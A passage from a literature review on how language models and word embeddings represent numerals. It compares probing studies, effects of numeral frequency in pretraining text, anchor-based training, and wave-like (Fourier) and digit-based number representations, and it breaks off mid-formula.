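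The arrangement of the embeddings matters just as much. In *Methods for Numeracy-Preserving Word Embeddings*, Sundararaman, Si and colleagues (2020) repeated the three tasks with vectors computed from each number's value. They converted the value to an angle, from 0 degrees at the bottom of a chosen range to 180 at the top, and used a vector pointing in that direction. On held-out integers from 0 to 9,999, the decoding error was 3.2, against 276 for the logarithmic input. Both inputs contain the exact value, so the difference comes from how easily a network can extract it.

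The embedding itself fails in Sundararaman and colleagues' method, which gives a random angle to every number outside a chosen range. These made up about 2% of the numbers in their text collections. No probe could recover the values of these numbers, however well it extrapolated, because the vectors contain no information about those values.

GloVe's embeddings of the numbers from 151 to 200 probably carry some information about order, because a probe trained on the whole range from 0 to 999 picked the largest of five held-out integers 78% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since the lists were spaced differently. The most likely reason for the chance-level score on 151–160 is that GloVe's vectors don't keep moving in the same direction as the numbers grow. They reflect the contexts in which each numeral appears, and the contexts of 180 aren't a continuation of those of 120. So a rule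 that works up to 150 gives poor answers beyond it, even though a probe trained on the higher numbers could learn a rule for them.

A more recent experiment shows the same limitation when the notation of the numbers changes but their size does not. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B. A probe trained on both ordinary and scientific notation (570 and 5.7 × 10²) explained over 99.8% of the variation in the held-out values. A probe trained only on ordinary notation explained 56% of the variation on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% on ordinary notation. The activations contained the information for both notations, but a probe trained on one learned a rule that worked less well on the other.

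A probe can also miss information inside its training range. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes built around wave patterns read newer models' embeddings much more accurately than linear probes do. Although a good score shows that the information is present in the embedding, a bad one may only mean that the probe was the wrong shape or trained on the wrong numbers.

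### What an untrained network gets right

Wallace and colleagues got surprisingly good results from a character CNN with random weights. On held-out integers from 0 to 9,999, a probe using its vectors found the largest number 84% of the time, compared with 72% for GloVe and 52% for BERT, both trained on billions of words. On 151–160, just outside the probe's training range, the untrained network scored 80% and ELMo 65%.

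The advantage comes from reading digits. Even a random filter responds the same way to the same characters, so 157 and 158 get similar vectors because they share most of their digits. GloVe has to learn the relation between the two from their contexts. For a character network, a number outside the probe's training range is also made of familiar digits. In a list drawn from 151 to 159, the largest number is the one with the largest last digit, as it was in the training lists from 141 to 149. Higher up, the probe has to compare numbers such as 187 and 191, but its training data had no three-digit numbers with an 8 or a 9 in the tens place. This may be why the untrained network fell to 41% on 151–200. The trained one did much better, at 73%.

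Software usually pads short strings with blanks on the right so that all strings have the same length. The first 1 in "11" then lines up with the first 1 in "110", although one stands for ten and the other for a hundred. Wallace and colleagues put the blanks on the left, which lines up units with units and tens with tens. This greatly reduced the errors of the character CNNs, so some of the skill with numbers came from the researchers' design.

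These controls make it harder to credit pretraining for a good probing score. ELMo, which reads characters with a CNN, had an error of 62 when decoding numbers up to 9,999, while the untrained CNN had a lower error of 44. Wallace and colleagues conclude that ELMo's advantage over BERT probably comes from its architecture.

### Measuring distances without a probe

*Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problems of probes by directly measuring how close the vectors of different numerals lie to each other. Its tests of magnitude have three levels of difficulty. For the number 3, the easiest test requires its vector to be closer to that of 4 than to that of the farthest number in the set, such as 1,000,000. The middle test requires it to be closer to the vector of 4 than to that of 5, and the hardest requires the vector of 4 to be the closest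 of all.

The tests used 2,260 numerals that all the published embeddings had in common. A 300-dimensional version of GloVe passed the easiest test 84% of the time, the middle one 63% and the hardest 18%. FastText, which also uses fragments of words, scored 96%, 60% and 14%. Random vectors scored about 50%, 50% and 0.04%. Jiang and colleagues later used the same tests and got similar results for skip-gram embeddings.

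The embeddings thus separate small numbers from very large ones but do not clearly separate numbers close in value. The words that appear around numbers may explain this. Naik and colleagues listed the words that most characteristically come right after numbers. For the numbers from 1 to 10, the list included "percent", "January" and "million". For numbers above 500, it included "census" and "election", which tend to follow years.

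These findings seem to contradict those of Wallace and colleagues, who concluded in the same year that GloVe captures magnitude well. But the distance between two vectors depends on every dimension, including those that reflect topic or grammar, while a trained probe can ignore these and use only the dimensions that vary with size. Naik and colleagues also found a hint of this. When they predicted a number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours, they could explain 41% to 83% of the variation with the published embeddings and 12% to 73% with embeddings they had trained themselves. GloVe does contain information about size, but size isn't the main factor in which vectors are close together.

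Naik and colleagues also tested numeration, the link between a numeral and its word form. In the easiest test, the vector for "3" must be closer to "three" than to "billion". One GloVe version passed 89% of the time, but another passed only 10%, far below chance, probably because "billion" and "million" often come straight after digits in text, which draws their vectors together. On the harder tests, nearly all the embeddings scored close to chance. But when Jiang and colleagues reran the test, ordinary skip-gram embeddings did very well, which they attributed to number words being common enough to train thoroughly. The two studies used different training text and different sets of words, so the result appears to depend heavily on these choices.

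Naik and colleagues tested the effect of exposure by training each kind of embedding twice, once on 56 million sentences that all contained numbers and once on 56 million sentences drawn at random. The extra numerals made no significant difference. In the middle magnitude test, for example, GloVe scored 49.5% with them and 49.1% without. These scores are averages over 31,860 tests, so a benefit limited to rare numerals could have gone unnoticed.

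### Why these numerals were not new to the embeddings

The numerals in the extrapolation tests were absent only from the probe's training data, since Wallace and colleagues made sure that GloVe and word2vec had a vector for each of them. Negative numbers may be an exception, because the paper states in one place that GloVe and word2vec have no entries for them but reports results for both on negative numbers.

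Some of the worst errors in the decoding test were on integers just below 2,000, which are recent years and among the most common numerals on the web. With BERT, the probe placed them near 500 because its training range ended there. Rarity can't explain that error. Testing whether rarity also matters would require comparing common and rare numerals of about the same size, using the same probe and range.

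## Does it matter how often a numeral appeared in the pretraining text?

Language models have generally been more accurate with numerals that were common in their pretraining text. Frequency is harder to establish as the cause, because common numerals also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with anyway. Whether total absence does extra harm is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues looked at absence from one text collection, and Razeghi and colleagues looked at frequency. Both used models that are now several years old, so their figures are weak evidence about current ones.

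### Tying rare numerals to familiar ones

The method in *Laying Anchors* is to write a familiar number of similar size next to each numeral in the training text. Sharma and colleagues call the familiar number an anchor. To choose the anchors, they collected all the numerals in WikiText-103 and fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the spread of numerals along the number line as a sum of bell curves:

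p(n) = Σ π(k) N(n; μ(k), σ(k)²)

Here N is a bell curve with centre μ(k) and width σ(k), and the weight π(k) is the share of the numerals that curve k accounts for. Fitting adjusts the centres, widths and weights until the sum matches the data. Sharma and colleagues tried between 10 and 5,000 curves and chose 1,000, where standard measures of fit levelled off. They used the centres of these curves as the anchors. More of the curves lie where numerals are dense, so the anchors are close together among common numbers such as years and far apart in the millions.

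Suppose the anchor nearest to 4761 is 4700. In the training text, a phrase like "a town of 4761 people" then has a special marker and 4700 inserted after 4761. Sharma and colleagues trained four versions, which would treat this example roughly as follows.

| Version | What follows 4761 in the text |
|---|---|
| Linear | A marker, then 4700 |
| Linear with direction | A marker meaning "the anchor is to the left", then 4700 |
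| Logarithmic | A marker, then a value close to 8.47, the natural logarithm of 4761 |
| Logarithmic with direction | A marker for left or right, then a value close to 8.47 |

The logarithmic versions follow a theory that people perceive the step from one number to the next as smaller when the numbers are larger. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 11 are 0.095 apart, while 4761 and 4762 are 0.0002 apart.

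BERT's ordinary training hides a random 15% of the tokens and has the model predict them. Sharma and colleagues hid the anchors instead. To predict 4700 from 4761, a model must represent roughly how large 4761 is. Nearby numerals such as 4690 and 4761 may also share the anchor 4700, so training should pull their representations together. Ordinary text gives no such signal, because the usual loss ignores how far a wrong numeral is from the right one. A numeral that never occurs in WikiText-103 never gets an anchor during training, though, so the method can help with it only through the pieces it shares with numerals that did get one.

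### Seen and unseen numerals side by side

Sharma and colleagues compared the four anchor models with two earlier BERT variants. GenBERT had extra training on a million generated arithmetic and comparison prompts, and MWP-BERT on solving maths word problems. They used the tests of Wallace and colleagues, plus one for finding the smallest number in a list. Every integer up to 1,000 occurs in WikiText-103, so seen and unseen numerals can be compared only above 1,000.

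The table gives the log-RMSE for decoding a number and for adding two numbers, with seen numerals before the slash and unseen ones after it. If log-RMSE is the typical error in the number's natural logarithm, as the name suggests, 0.0132 is an error of about 1.3%, or about 66 for a number near 5,000.

| Model | Decoding, 1,000 to 10,000 | Decoding, 10,000 to 10 billion | Addition, 1,000 to 10,000 | Addition, 10,000 to 10 billion |
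|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT | 0.0215 / 0.0132 | 0.0639 / 0.0602 | 0.0237 / 0.0130 | 0.0905 / 0.0922 |
| MWP-BERT | 0.0150 / 0.0097 | 0.0540 / 0.0537 | 0.0200 / 0.1205 | 0.0871 / 0.0788 |
| Linear anchors | 0.0074 / 0.0059 | 0.0344 / 0.0328 | 0.0102 / 0.0082 | 0.0442 / 0.0419 |
| Linear, with direction | 0.0057 / 0.0043 | 0.0290 / 0.0278 | 0.0089 / 0.0067 | 0.0426 / 0.0409 |
| Logarithmic anchors | 0.0049 / 0.0033 | 0.0375 / 0.0338 | 0.0084 / 0.0043 | 0.0572 / 0.0557 |
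| Logarithmic, with direction | 0.0054 / 0.0029 | 0.0375 / 0.0347 | 0.0106 / 0.0033 | 0.0585 / 0.0625 |

On the decoding task, the error was lower for unseen numerals than for seen ones in all twelve comparisons. On the addition task, it was lower in nine of twelve. Two of the three exceptions are small, and the third is MWP-BERT's error of 0.1205 on unseen numbers between 1,000 and 10,000, six times its error on seen ones. That figure is odd, because MWP-BERT did better on much larger unseen numbers and decoded unseen numerals in that range more accurately than GenBERT did. A misplaced decimal point would explain it, but nothing in the paper confirms that.

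The list tests also show no penalty for unseen numerals. Across six models, two tests and two ranges, accuracy was higher on unseen numerals in 12 cases, lower in 11 and equal in one. The scores are noisy. They are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 lists per test, and with that many lists chance alone would shift a score of 85% by about 2.5 points. For numerals between 1,000 and 10,000, the linear anchor model found the largest number in 63% of lists of seen numerals and 84.5% of lists of unseen ones. A gap that large probably comes from one bad training run of the classifier.

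The size of the numbers mattered much more. GenBERT's decoding error was higher for numbers above 10,000 than for those between 1,000 and 10,000, by a factor of about three for seen numerals and more than four for unseen ones. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the upper range covers six powers of ten and the lower only one. But error did not rise steadily with size. It was largest, at 0.0926, for numbers from 1 to 100, where missing by one can be a large percentage error.

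Unseen numerals probably did better in the lower range because they tend to be larger than the seen ones. Larger numerals are rarer in text, and many numerals around 2,000 appear as years, so those missing from WikiText-103 are likely to be closer to 10,000. An error of 50 is 5% of 1,000 but only 0.5% of 10,000. Because the comparison doesn't quite match seen and unseen numerals for size, it would be wrong to conclude that absence helps.

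The anchors did help on unseen numerals above 10,000, cutting the decoding error from 0.054–0.060 to 0.028–0.035. Direction marks helped most in that range with the linear version, where the anchors are far apart, and logarithms worked better for smaller numbers. But the improvement on seen numerals was about as large, so the anchors seem to have improved how the model represents size in general, with no special benefit for unseen numerals. The experiment also lacks a version of BERT trained for the same six passes over plain WikiText-103, so it can't separate the effect of the anchors from that of the extra training.

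### What "unseen" and the probes leave open

Numerals missing from WikiText-103 may still have occurred in BERT's much larger pretraining text. The anchor models apparently started from pretrained BERT, so they may have seen these numerals too, and GenBERT's generated prompts were full of numbers. All six models may therefore have encountered the numerals classed as unseen, in which case equal scores on seen and unseen numerals would be expected.

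For decoding and addition, Sharma and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees as probes. Each probe adds up the outputs of 1,000 decision trees. A tree applies at most five yes-or-no tests in sequence to the embedding, such as whether its 40th value exceeds 0.2, and then returns one of a fixed set of values it learned in training. The total therefore stays close to the edge of the training range even when the true number lies far beyond it. The low errors imply that the probes were trained on numbers of about the same size as those in the test.

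Sharma and colleagues don't state which numerals those were. If the probes trained on seen numerals and were accurate on unseen ones, the model must arrange both kinds in the same way, which would be strong evidence that absence does little harm. If they trained on some unseen numerals and predicted others, the result shows only that the embeddings of unseen numerals carry information about size. Either result is evidence that unseen numerals aren't meaningless to BERT, which builds them from mostly common word pieces.

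### Common numerals against very common ones

Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each integer of up to six digits appears in the Pile, the pretraining text of GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. They then asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", preceded by solved examples ("shots"). The first operand was always below 100 and the second between 1 and 50.

For each first operand they calculated the average accuracy over all its questions and ranked the operands by frequency. The performance gap is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

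Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%)

Each operation had 5,000 questions and 50 second operands, so there must have been about 100 first operands, or about ten in each tenth. Razeghi and colleagues also ranked questions by how often the first operand and the correct answer appeared within five words of each other. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Shots | Multiplication: accuracy | Gap by operand | Gap by operand and answer | Addition: accuracy | Gap by operand | Gap by operand and answer |
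|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 30.8 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 29.6 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but the 77.6-point gap between the most and least common operands means that it got at least 77.6% right for the ten or so most common. Accuracy also differed a lot between some numbers of almost equal size. It was more than 20 points higher for multiplying by 24 than by 23.

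The gap in addition was much smaller, 16.8 points, although the questions used the same numerals. If accuracy for the most common tenth of operands was at least average, GPT-J still answered more than 70% of the additions correctly for the least common operands. It therefore seems unlikely that GPT-J represented those numerals badly, because a poor representation of 87 would hurt 87 + 18 as much as 87 × 18. More likely, GPT-J had learned a fairly general way to add but relied on remembered products to multiply, and had seen more products of common numbers.

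Unit conversions show the same contrast. With 16 examples, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds correctly 58% of the time, and the accuracy gap between common and rare combinations of number and unit was 83 percentage points. It converted decades to years correctly every time, with no gap. That conversion only requires adding a zero to the number, so the model could apply a rule instead of recalling individual cases.

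Razeghi and colleagues then replaced "times" or "plus" with the symbol #, so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. With 16 examples, it got 11% of the multiplications right and had a gap of 39.6 points. Two smaller models trained on the same text, GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, were less accurate at arithmetic and also succeeded mainly on the more frequent numbers. Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare between tasks, though, because a model that gets almost everything wrong cannot have a large gap. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J got only 1.6% of additions right, so its gap of 8.4 points was about half the largest possible.

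Even the least frequent of these operands were common, so the experiment provides little evidence about numerals absent from the training data. Razeghi and colleagues also state that they make no causal claim and that they may have missed other influences on accuracy.

### Size, roundness and the frequency of the answer

The most obvious other influence is size. In logarithms, the rule that Dorogovtsev and colleagues found for ordinary numbers on the web is

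log(frequency) = constant − 1.3 × log(n).

For numbers that follow this rule exactly, size determines frequency, so no statistical method can separate the effects of the two. Only exceptions to the rule can help separate them, and these are mostly round numbers, years, and numbers with a special use, such as 24 or 737.

Among the integers below 100, the ten most frequent are probably mostly single digits and round numbers, while the least frequent are mostly large and not round. By any method, 3 × 18 = 54 is easier to compute than 87 × 18 = 1,566. Larger products are also a separate problem for GPT-J, because it shares GPT-2's vocabulary, which splits most integers above 521 irregularly.

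Some researchers treat a number's size and frequency as a single factor. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in school maths problems to see whether a model still answers correctly. The paper measures the "large-number effect" by adding the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in a question, so a question containing 45 and 4,500 would score 1.65 + 3.65 = 5.3. The logarithm stands for both the number of digits and the expected rarity of the number in training data. That is reasonable for separating arithmetic difficulty from faulty reasoning, but if accuracy falls as the measure rises, the cause could be either the number of digits or the rarity.

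*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) better separates the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size. It tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted the items in lists of 1 to 100 characters or words, using 30 lists of each length, and estimated each number's frequency from a billion words of web text. In all four combinations of model and task, accuracy followed the frequency of the correct answer more closely than its size. The rank correlations (where 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly) were 0.74 to 0.88 for frequency and 0.57 to 0.81 for size. For characters, the difference was sometimes slight, as with GPT-3.5 (0.84 for frequency against 0.81 for size).

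They also compared common and rare numbers of the same average size. They picked numbers at least twice as frequent as their neighbours up to two places away, and tested those neighbours as well. The average sizes match because the average of n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2 is n. Both models were much more accurate when the correct answer was a common number.

That rules out size as the whole explanation, but not roundness, because numbers twice as common as their neighbours are usually round. Suppose a model loses count in a long list and guesses 100. It will be right when there are exactly 100 items and wrong when there are 98 or 99, even if it represents all three numbers equally well. So the experiment shows that models tend to write common numbers, not that they understand rare ones poorly. *Embers of Autoregression* reports the same asymmetry for text in general. The probability of the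 correct output had a significant effect in every task tested, but the probability of the input did so only in some.

*Benford's Curse* found a similar preference among individual digits. The models tended to produce small digits, and this tendency was stronger in the first wrong digit of an incorrect number. Removing the neurons most responsible for this preference corrected some of the errors, so it causes some mistakes.

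How often a calculation occurs in the pretraining text may matter more than how often its numerals do. In another experiment from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 had to apply one of two formulas to the same input numbers. It got 33% right for (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the web, and none for (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. When the researchers matched the answers instead of the inputs, the scores were 44% and 0%. Numeral frequency can't explain the difference, because the two formulas shared the same inputs in the first comparison and the same answers in the second.

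The same may be true of Razeghi and colleagues' results. For multiplication, the gap was always larger when they counted the operand together with the answer than when they counted the operand alone. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for facts about countries, companies and other subjects. How simply the model represented the link between two terms correlated more strongly with how often they occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). If arithmetic works the same way, a common operand helps mainly because the text contains more calculations that involve it. Multiplying by 24 may be easier than multiplying by 23 because people so often convert days to hours.

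### Changing the frequencies on purpose

Researchers can avoid these confounders by controlling the training text. Three studies from 2026 do this, but none varies the frequency of ordinary numerals.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models of 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They mixed ordinary web text with generated sentences that stated the right answer. Early in training, the models chose the country that appeared more often in the text, so they would have picked France, which appears about three times as often as Brazil. Next they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. They compared the areas only later, and only if generated sentences made up at least 0.1% of the training text.

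To test whether uneven frequencies caused the models' early bias toward more common names, Chan and colleagues sampled the text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The bias became much weaker, and the models learned the real comparison sooner. With natural frequencies, the bias faded but never disappeared, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. The same three phases appeared in checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text alone.

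This provides the causal evidence that Razeghi and colleagues' study lacks, but for names rather than numerals. When a model compares the sizes of countries, choosing the more common name is a useful shortcut, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. For numbers, the model would have to choose the rarer numeral, which is usually the larger. A model could get many comparisons right by judging rarity alone and would then fail on exceptions, such as 2004 against 1873 or 1000 against 997. Chan and colleagues didn't test this.

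Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested something closer to numbers, an artificial number line. They gave 100 random vocabulary tokens a hidden order and inserted examples into the pretraining text, each containing two of the tokens and a label for how they compare. Each model saw half of the 10,000 possible pairs in training and had to infer the rest. The researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and varied the frequency of the examples from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

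Larger models learned the order from much rarer examples than small ones did. They also got unseen pairs right, so they had learned the order rather than just memorized the pairs. In models that had learned it, the 100 tokens lay in order along a single direction in the first layer's activations, which is the kind of arrangement a probe would need to read off size.

Spacing also mattered. Models learned the task less well when Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, though the total was the same. In small models, updates from ordinary text overwrote what the rare examples had taught before the next ones arrived, while larger models kept more of it and built on it. So the number of occurrences a rare numeral needs probably depends on model size, and a threshold measured on GPT-J would not apply to a model many times larger. But Huang and colleagues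 varied how often the whole set of tokens appeared, not how often each token appeared relative to the others.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested the effect of leaving a number out of training. They trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on sums and differences of two to four single digits, such as 2−1+4+5=10. Zero never appeared in the training questions or as a whole answer, only as the last digit of answers like 10 or 20. Some of the models had first learned from ordinary text, from which the researchers had removed mathematical symbols and almost all digits by converting numbers to words or discarding documents.

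None of the models could handle zero after 50,000 training steps, with or without the language training, even though they had mastered the questions without zero. Zeng and colleagues then tried two larger pretrained models, Llama-3.2 and Pythia, each with about a billion parameters. Because these had already been trained on plenty of arithmetic, the researchers gave them new tokens for the digits and symbols, and both models also failed on zero.

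A few training examples containing a zero largely fixed the failure. When 64 of the 10,000 training questions contained a zero, the model with language training got more than 60% of the zero questions right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model without language training needed about twice as many of these examples to reach the same accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other digits. Models did best without a digit from the middle of the range and worst without 0 or 9. In base 8, they did worst without 0 or 7, the ends of that range. A missing middle digit also ended up with an embedding similar to those of more other digits than a missing 0 or 9 did. This fits the pattern of good interpolation and poor extrapolation, although 0 also has unique arithmetic properties and 9 has a special role in carrying.

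These models lacked practice with a digit as an operand, whereas a numeral such as 48213 consists of digits that every current model has seen very many times. The closest real parallel is an older model with a separate token for a numeral that almost never occurred in training. For such a model, the experiment suggests that a numeral needs tens or hundreds of useful examples, and that a missing numeral does the least harm when the neighbouring numerals on both sides are familiar.

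## Do current models still represent numbers poorly?

Newer models represent the integers from 0 to 999 very accurately, but the evidence for longer numerals is mixed. Llama 3 (Meta), OLMo 2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and Phi 4 (Microsoft), all open models from 2024 and early 2025, have one token for each of these integers. Even the less popular integers are common in text. So no numeral is out of vocabulary for these models, and no short numeral depends on a token that was rare in training.

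Any longer numeral is a combination of familiar pieces, such as 482 and 13 for 48213 in Llama 3. A model therefore needs good representations of the thousand pieces and a way to combine them. Researchers can check either only with access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models, not the strongest closed ones.

### Reading a number from waves

Earlier probes of language models suggested that the models represent numbers only approximately. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The probes' predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. A more flexible probe, a small two-layer network, did no better. Yet Mistral 7B could answer most four-digit additions correctly, which would be impossible if it only had its inputs to within a few percent. Either the model had more precise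 information than the probes found, or it got the answers some other way.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for repeating patterns across the embeddings of consecutive integers. In many pretrained models they found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 347, so it encodes the last digit. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

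One can picture each wave as a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. For the number n, the hand's angle, or phase, is

angle = 360° × (n mod T) / T,

where n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T. The table works this out for 347 and two other numbers. It uses the three periods that Zhou and colleagues found and adds two slower hands for illustration.

| Period T | 347 mod T | Angle for 347 | Angle for 348 | Angle for 357 |
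|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | 172.8° | 205.2° |
| 1,000 | 347 | 124.9° | 125.3° | 128.5° |

If noise can shift every hand by up to 5°, the slowest hand, with period 1000, narrows the number 347 only to the range from 334 to 360. The hand with period 100 narrows this to 346, 347 or 348, and the hand with period 10 picks out 347, because its positions are 36° apart. A single straight number line from 0 to 999 with the same relative precision would leave all 27 candidates. Vectors store each angle as its cosine and sine, which for 347 and period 10 are −0.31 and −0.95.

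Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe around this idea. For an embedding x, it gives every integer n a score:

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

Here s(n) is a list of sines and cosines of n at a fixed set of frequencies. The probe learns two matrices, W_in and W_out, which turn the embedding and s(n) into lists of 100 numbers each, and their dot product scores how well they match. The probe's answer is the integer with the highest score.

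The fixed wave list lets the probe identify integers it never saw in training. A model has only one embedding for 347, so an ordinary classifier trained without it has no way to recognise it. This probe uses the same W_out for all integers and computes s(347) from a formula, so it can identify 347 from what it learned about the others.

### A test on tokens the probe had not seen

Kadlčík and colleagues split the thousand number tokens into 20 groups. They trained the probe on 19 groups, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The probe had to pick the exact integer out of all thousand. Its accuracy was near-perfect on almost all the models, which had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It consistently beat a linear probe, a logarithmic one, and a version that replaced the waves with binary digits. It scored zero on random vectors and on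 embeddings shuffled among the integers. These controls matter because in the 2019 experiments by Wallace and colleagues, untrained networks often scored as well as pretrained ones.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the probe did badly on them. But the model got 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, while the smaller OLMo 2 13B got 0.21% and 0.17% wrong. So OLMo 2 32B must represent numbers in some other form, or its later layers must make up for the irregular embeddings.

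In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Rarity can't explain all four errors, since 0 and 4 are among the most common numerals. 0 and 999 are at the ends of the range, where the probe has neighbouring numbers on only one side.

These misread embeddings were associated with extra errors in addition but not in subtraction. The addition test used operands from 1 to 499, of which only 4 was misread. It occurs in about 0.4% of the possible pairs but was involved in 4.6% of the model's addition errors, more than ten times the expected share. In subtraction, the misread operands 4, 977 and 999 occur in about 0.6% of the pairs and accounted for 0.4% of the errors.

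Kadlčík and colleagues then repaired the four embeddings by freezing the probe and adjusting each embedding until the probe decoded it correctly, which made it fit the pattern of the other numbers. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions with one of the four as an operand or the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is some of the best evidence that a bad embedding causes errors, though it covers four tokens in one small model. Most of the errors remained. After the repair, the error rate on these additions was still about five times the 2.6% that Llama 3 1B had on additions in general, so either the repair was incomplete or these sums are hard for another reason.

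### How far the pattern extends

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, studied how models represent numbers in the layers after the embedding. They put the numbers in ordinary text, including recipes, medical codes and legal documents, and improved the probe by letting it learn the frequency of each wave. On numbers it had not trained on, the probe was right more than 90% of the time in most layers of six models with up to 15 billion parameters. Accuracy was lower mainly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the other middle layers. But probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text, so studies that use only arithmetic may be misleading.

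The pattern is also very similar across models. Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, which makes the result look a little stronger than it is, but other tokens that the models share showed no comparable agreement.

To test numerals longer than three digits, the researchers replaced numbers in BBC news stories with values of two to six tokens, up to 18 digits long. Llama 3 splits 482130577, for example, into the tokens 482, 130 and 577. The researchers tested how much of the whole numeral a probe could recover from the model's activations at the last token, 577 in this example. In Llama 3 1B, the probe recovered the token just before it, 130, 99% of the time. Accuracy fell rapidly for numerals of more than three tokens,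 and the fifth token back was almost unrecoverable.

This is close to a direct test of numerals absent from the pretraining text. There are 900 million nine-digit integers, so a model will have seen many of them rarely or never, and a random 15-digit integer almost certainly did not appear in the text at all. For numerals of up to three tokens, the model evidently combines familiar pieces into a numeral that is probably new to it. The fall beyond three tokens is harder to interpret, because length and novelty increase together. The fall also doesn't mean that the model has lost the early digits. A Transformer can look back at the activations of earlier tokens, so 482 is still available at its own position even if the last position no longer contains it.

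Even GPT-2, whose irregular vocabulary makes the task harder, can largely combine the pieces of numerals up to six digits long. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested integers up to 999,999, which most models split into two or three tokens. They trained probes to read the last three digits from the activations at the final token. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score was 98% for the smallest GPT-2 and 92% for Llama 3 8B. This is a weak test for Llama, because most of these integers have six digits, and Llama's final token is then the last three digits. GPT-2 often splits those digits across tokens, so it has to combine them.

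### A line, a row of digits or a set of waves?

Researchers have described the form of these representations in several ways that seem incompatible. Each description has some causal evidence behind it, meaning that changing the activations changed the model's output.

*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) reports that in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, the embeddings of 1 to 100 lie roughly in order along the main directions of variation, and the spacing shrinks as the numbers grow. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found the same order and compression in the hidden activations of larger models. Zhu and colleagues showed that a number line like this affects answers. They gave Mistral 7B four-digit additions and pushed its activations along the direction that their probe associated with larger numbers. In the best group of layers, the model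 then gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the result shows control only over rough size.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model represented numbers as noisy positions on a number line, it would produce near misses instead. Levy and Geva then trained a separate circular probe for each digit, with 0 to 9 spaced around a circle. On held-out numbers below 2,000, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole value succeeded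 less than 1% of the time.

One experiment tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digits by rotating one digit's angle by half a circle, which should change 375 to 325, and asking the model to add zero to the number. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and that number or one close to it in about half. Similar edits along a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit code affects the model's output, but it is unlikely to be the only code the model uses, since at least 85% of the edits missed the exact target.

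*A set of waves.* In GPT-2 XL, which they had fine-tuned on addition, Zhou and colleagues found that slow waves supplied the approximate size of the answer and fast ones its remainder. For 15 + 93, some layers favoured numbers near 108 and others favoured all even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined waves and a line in one formula. They described the activation for a number a as a weighted mix of

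a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

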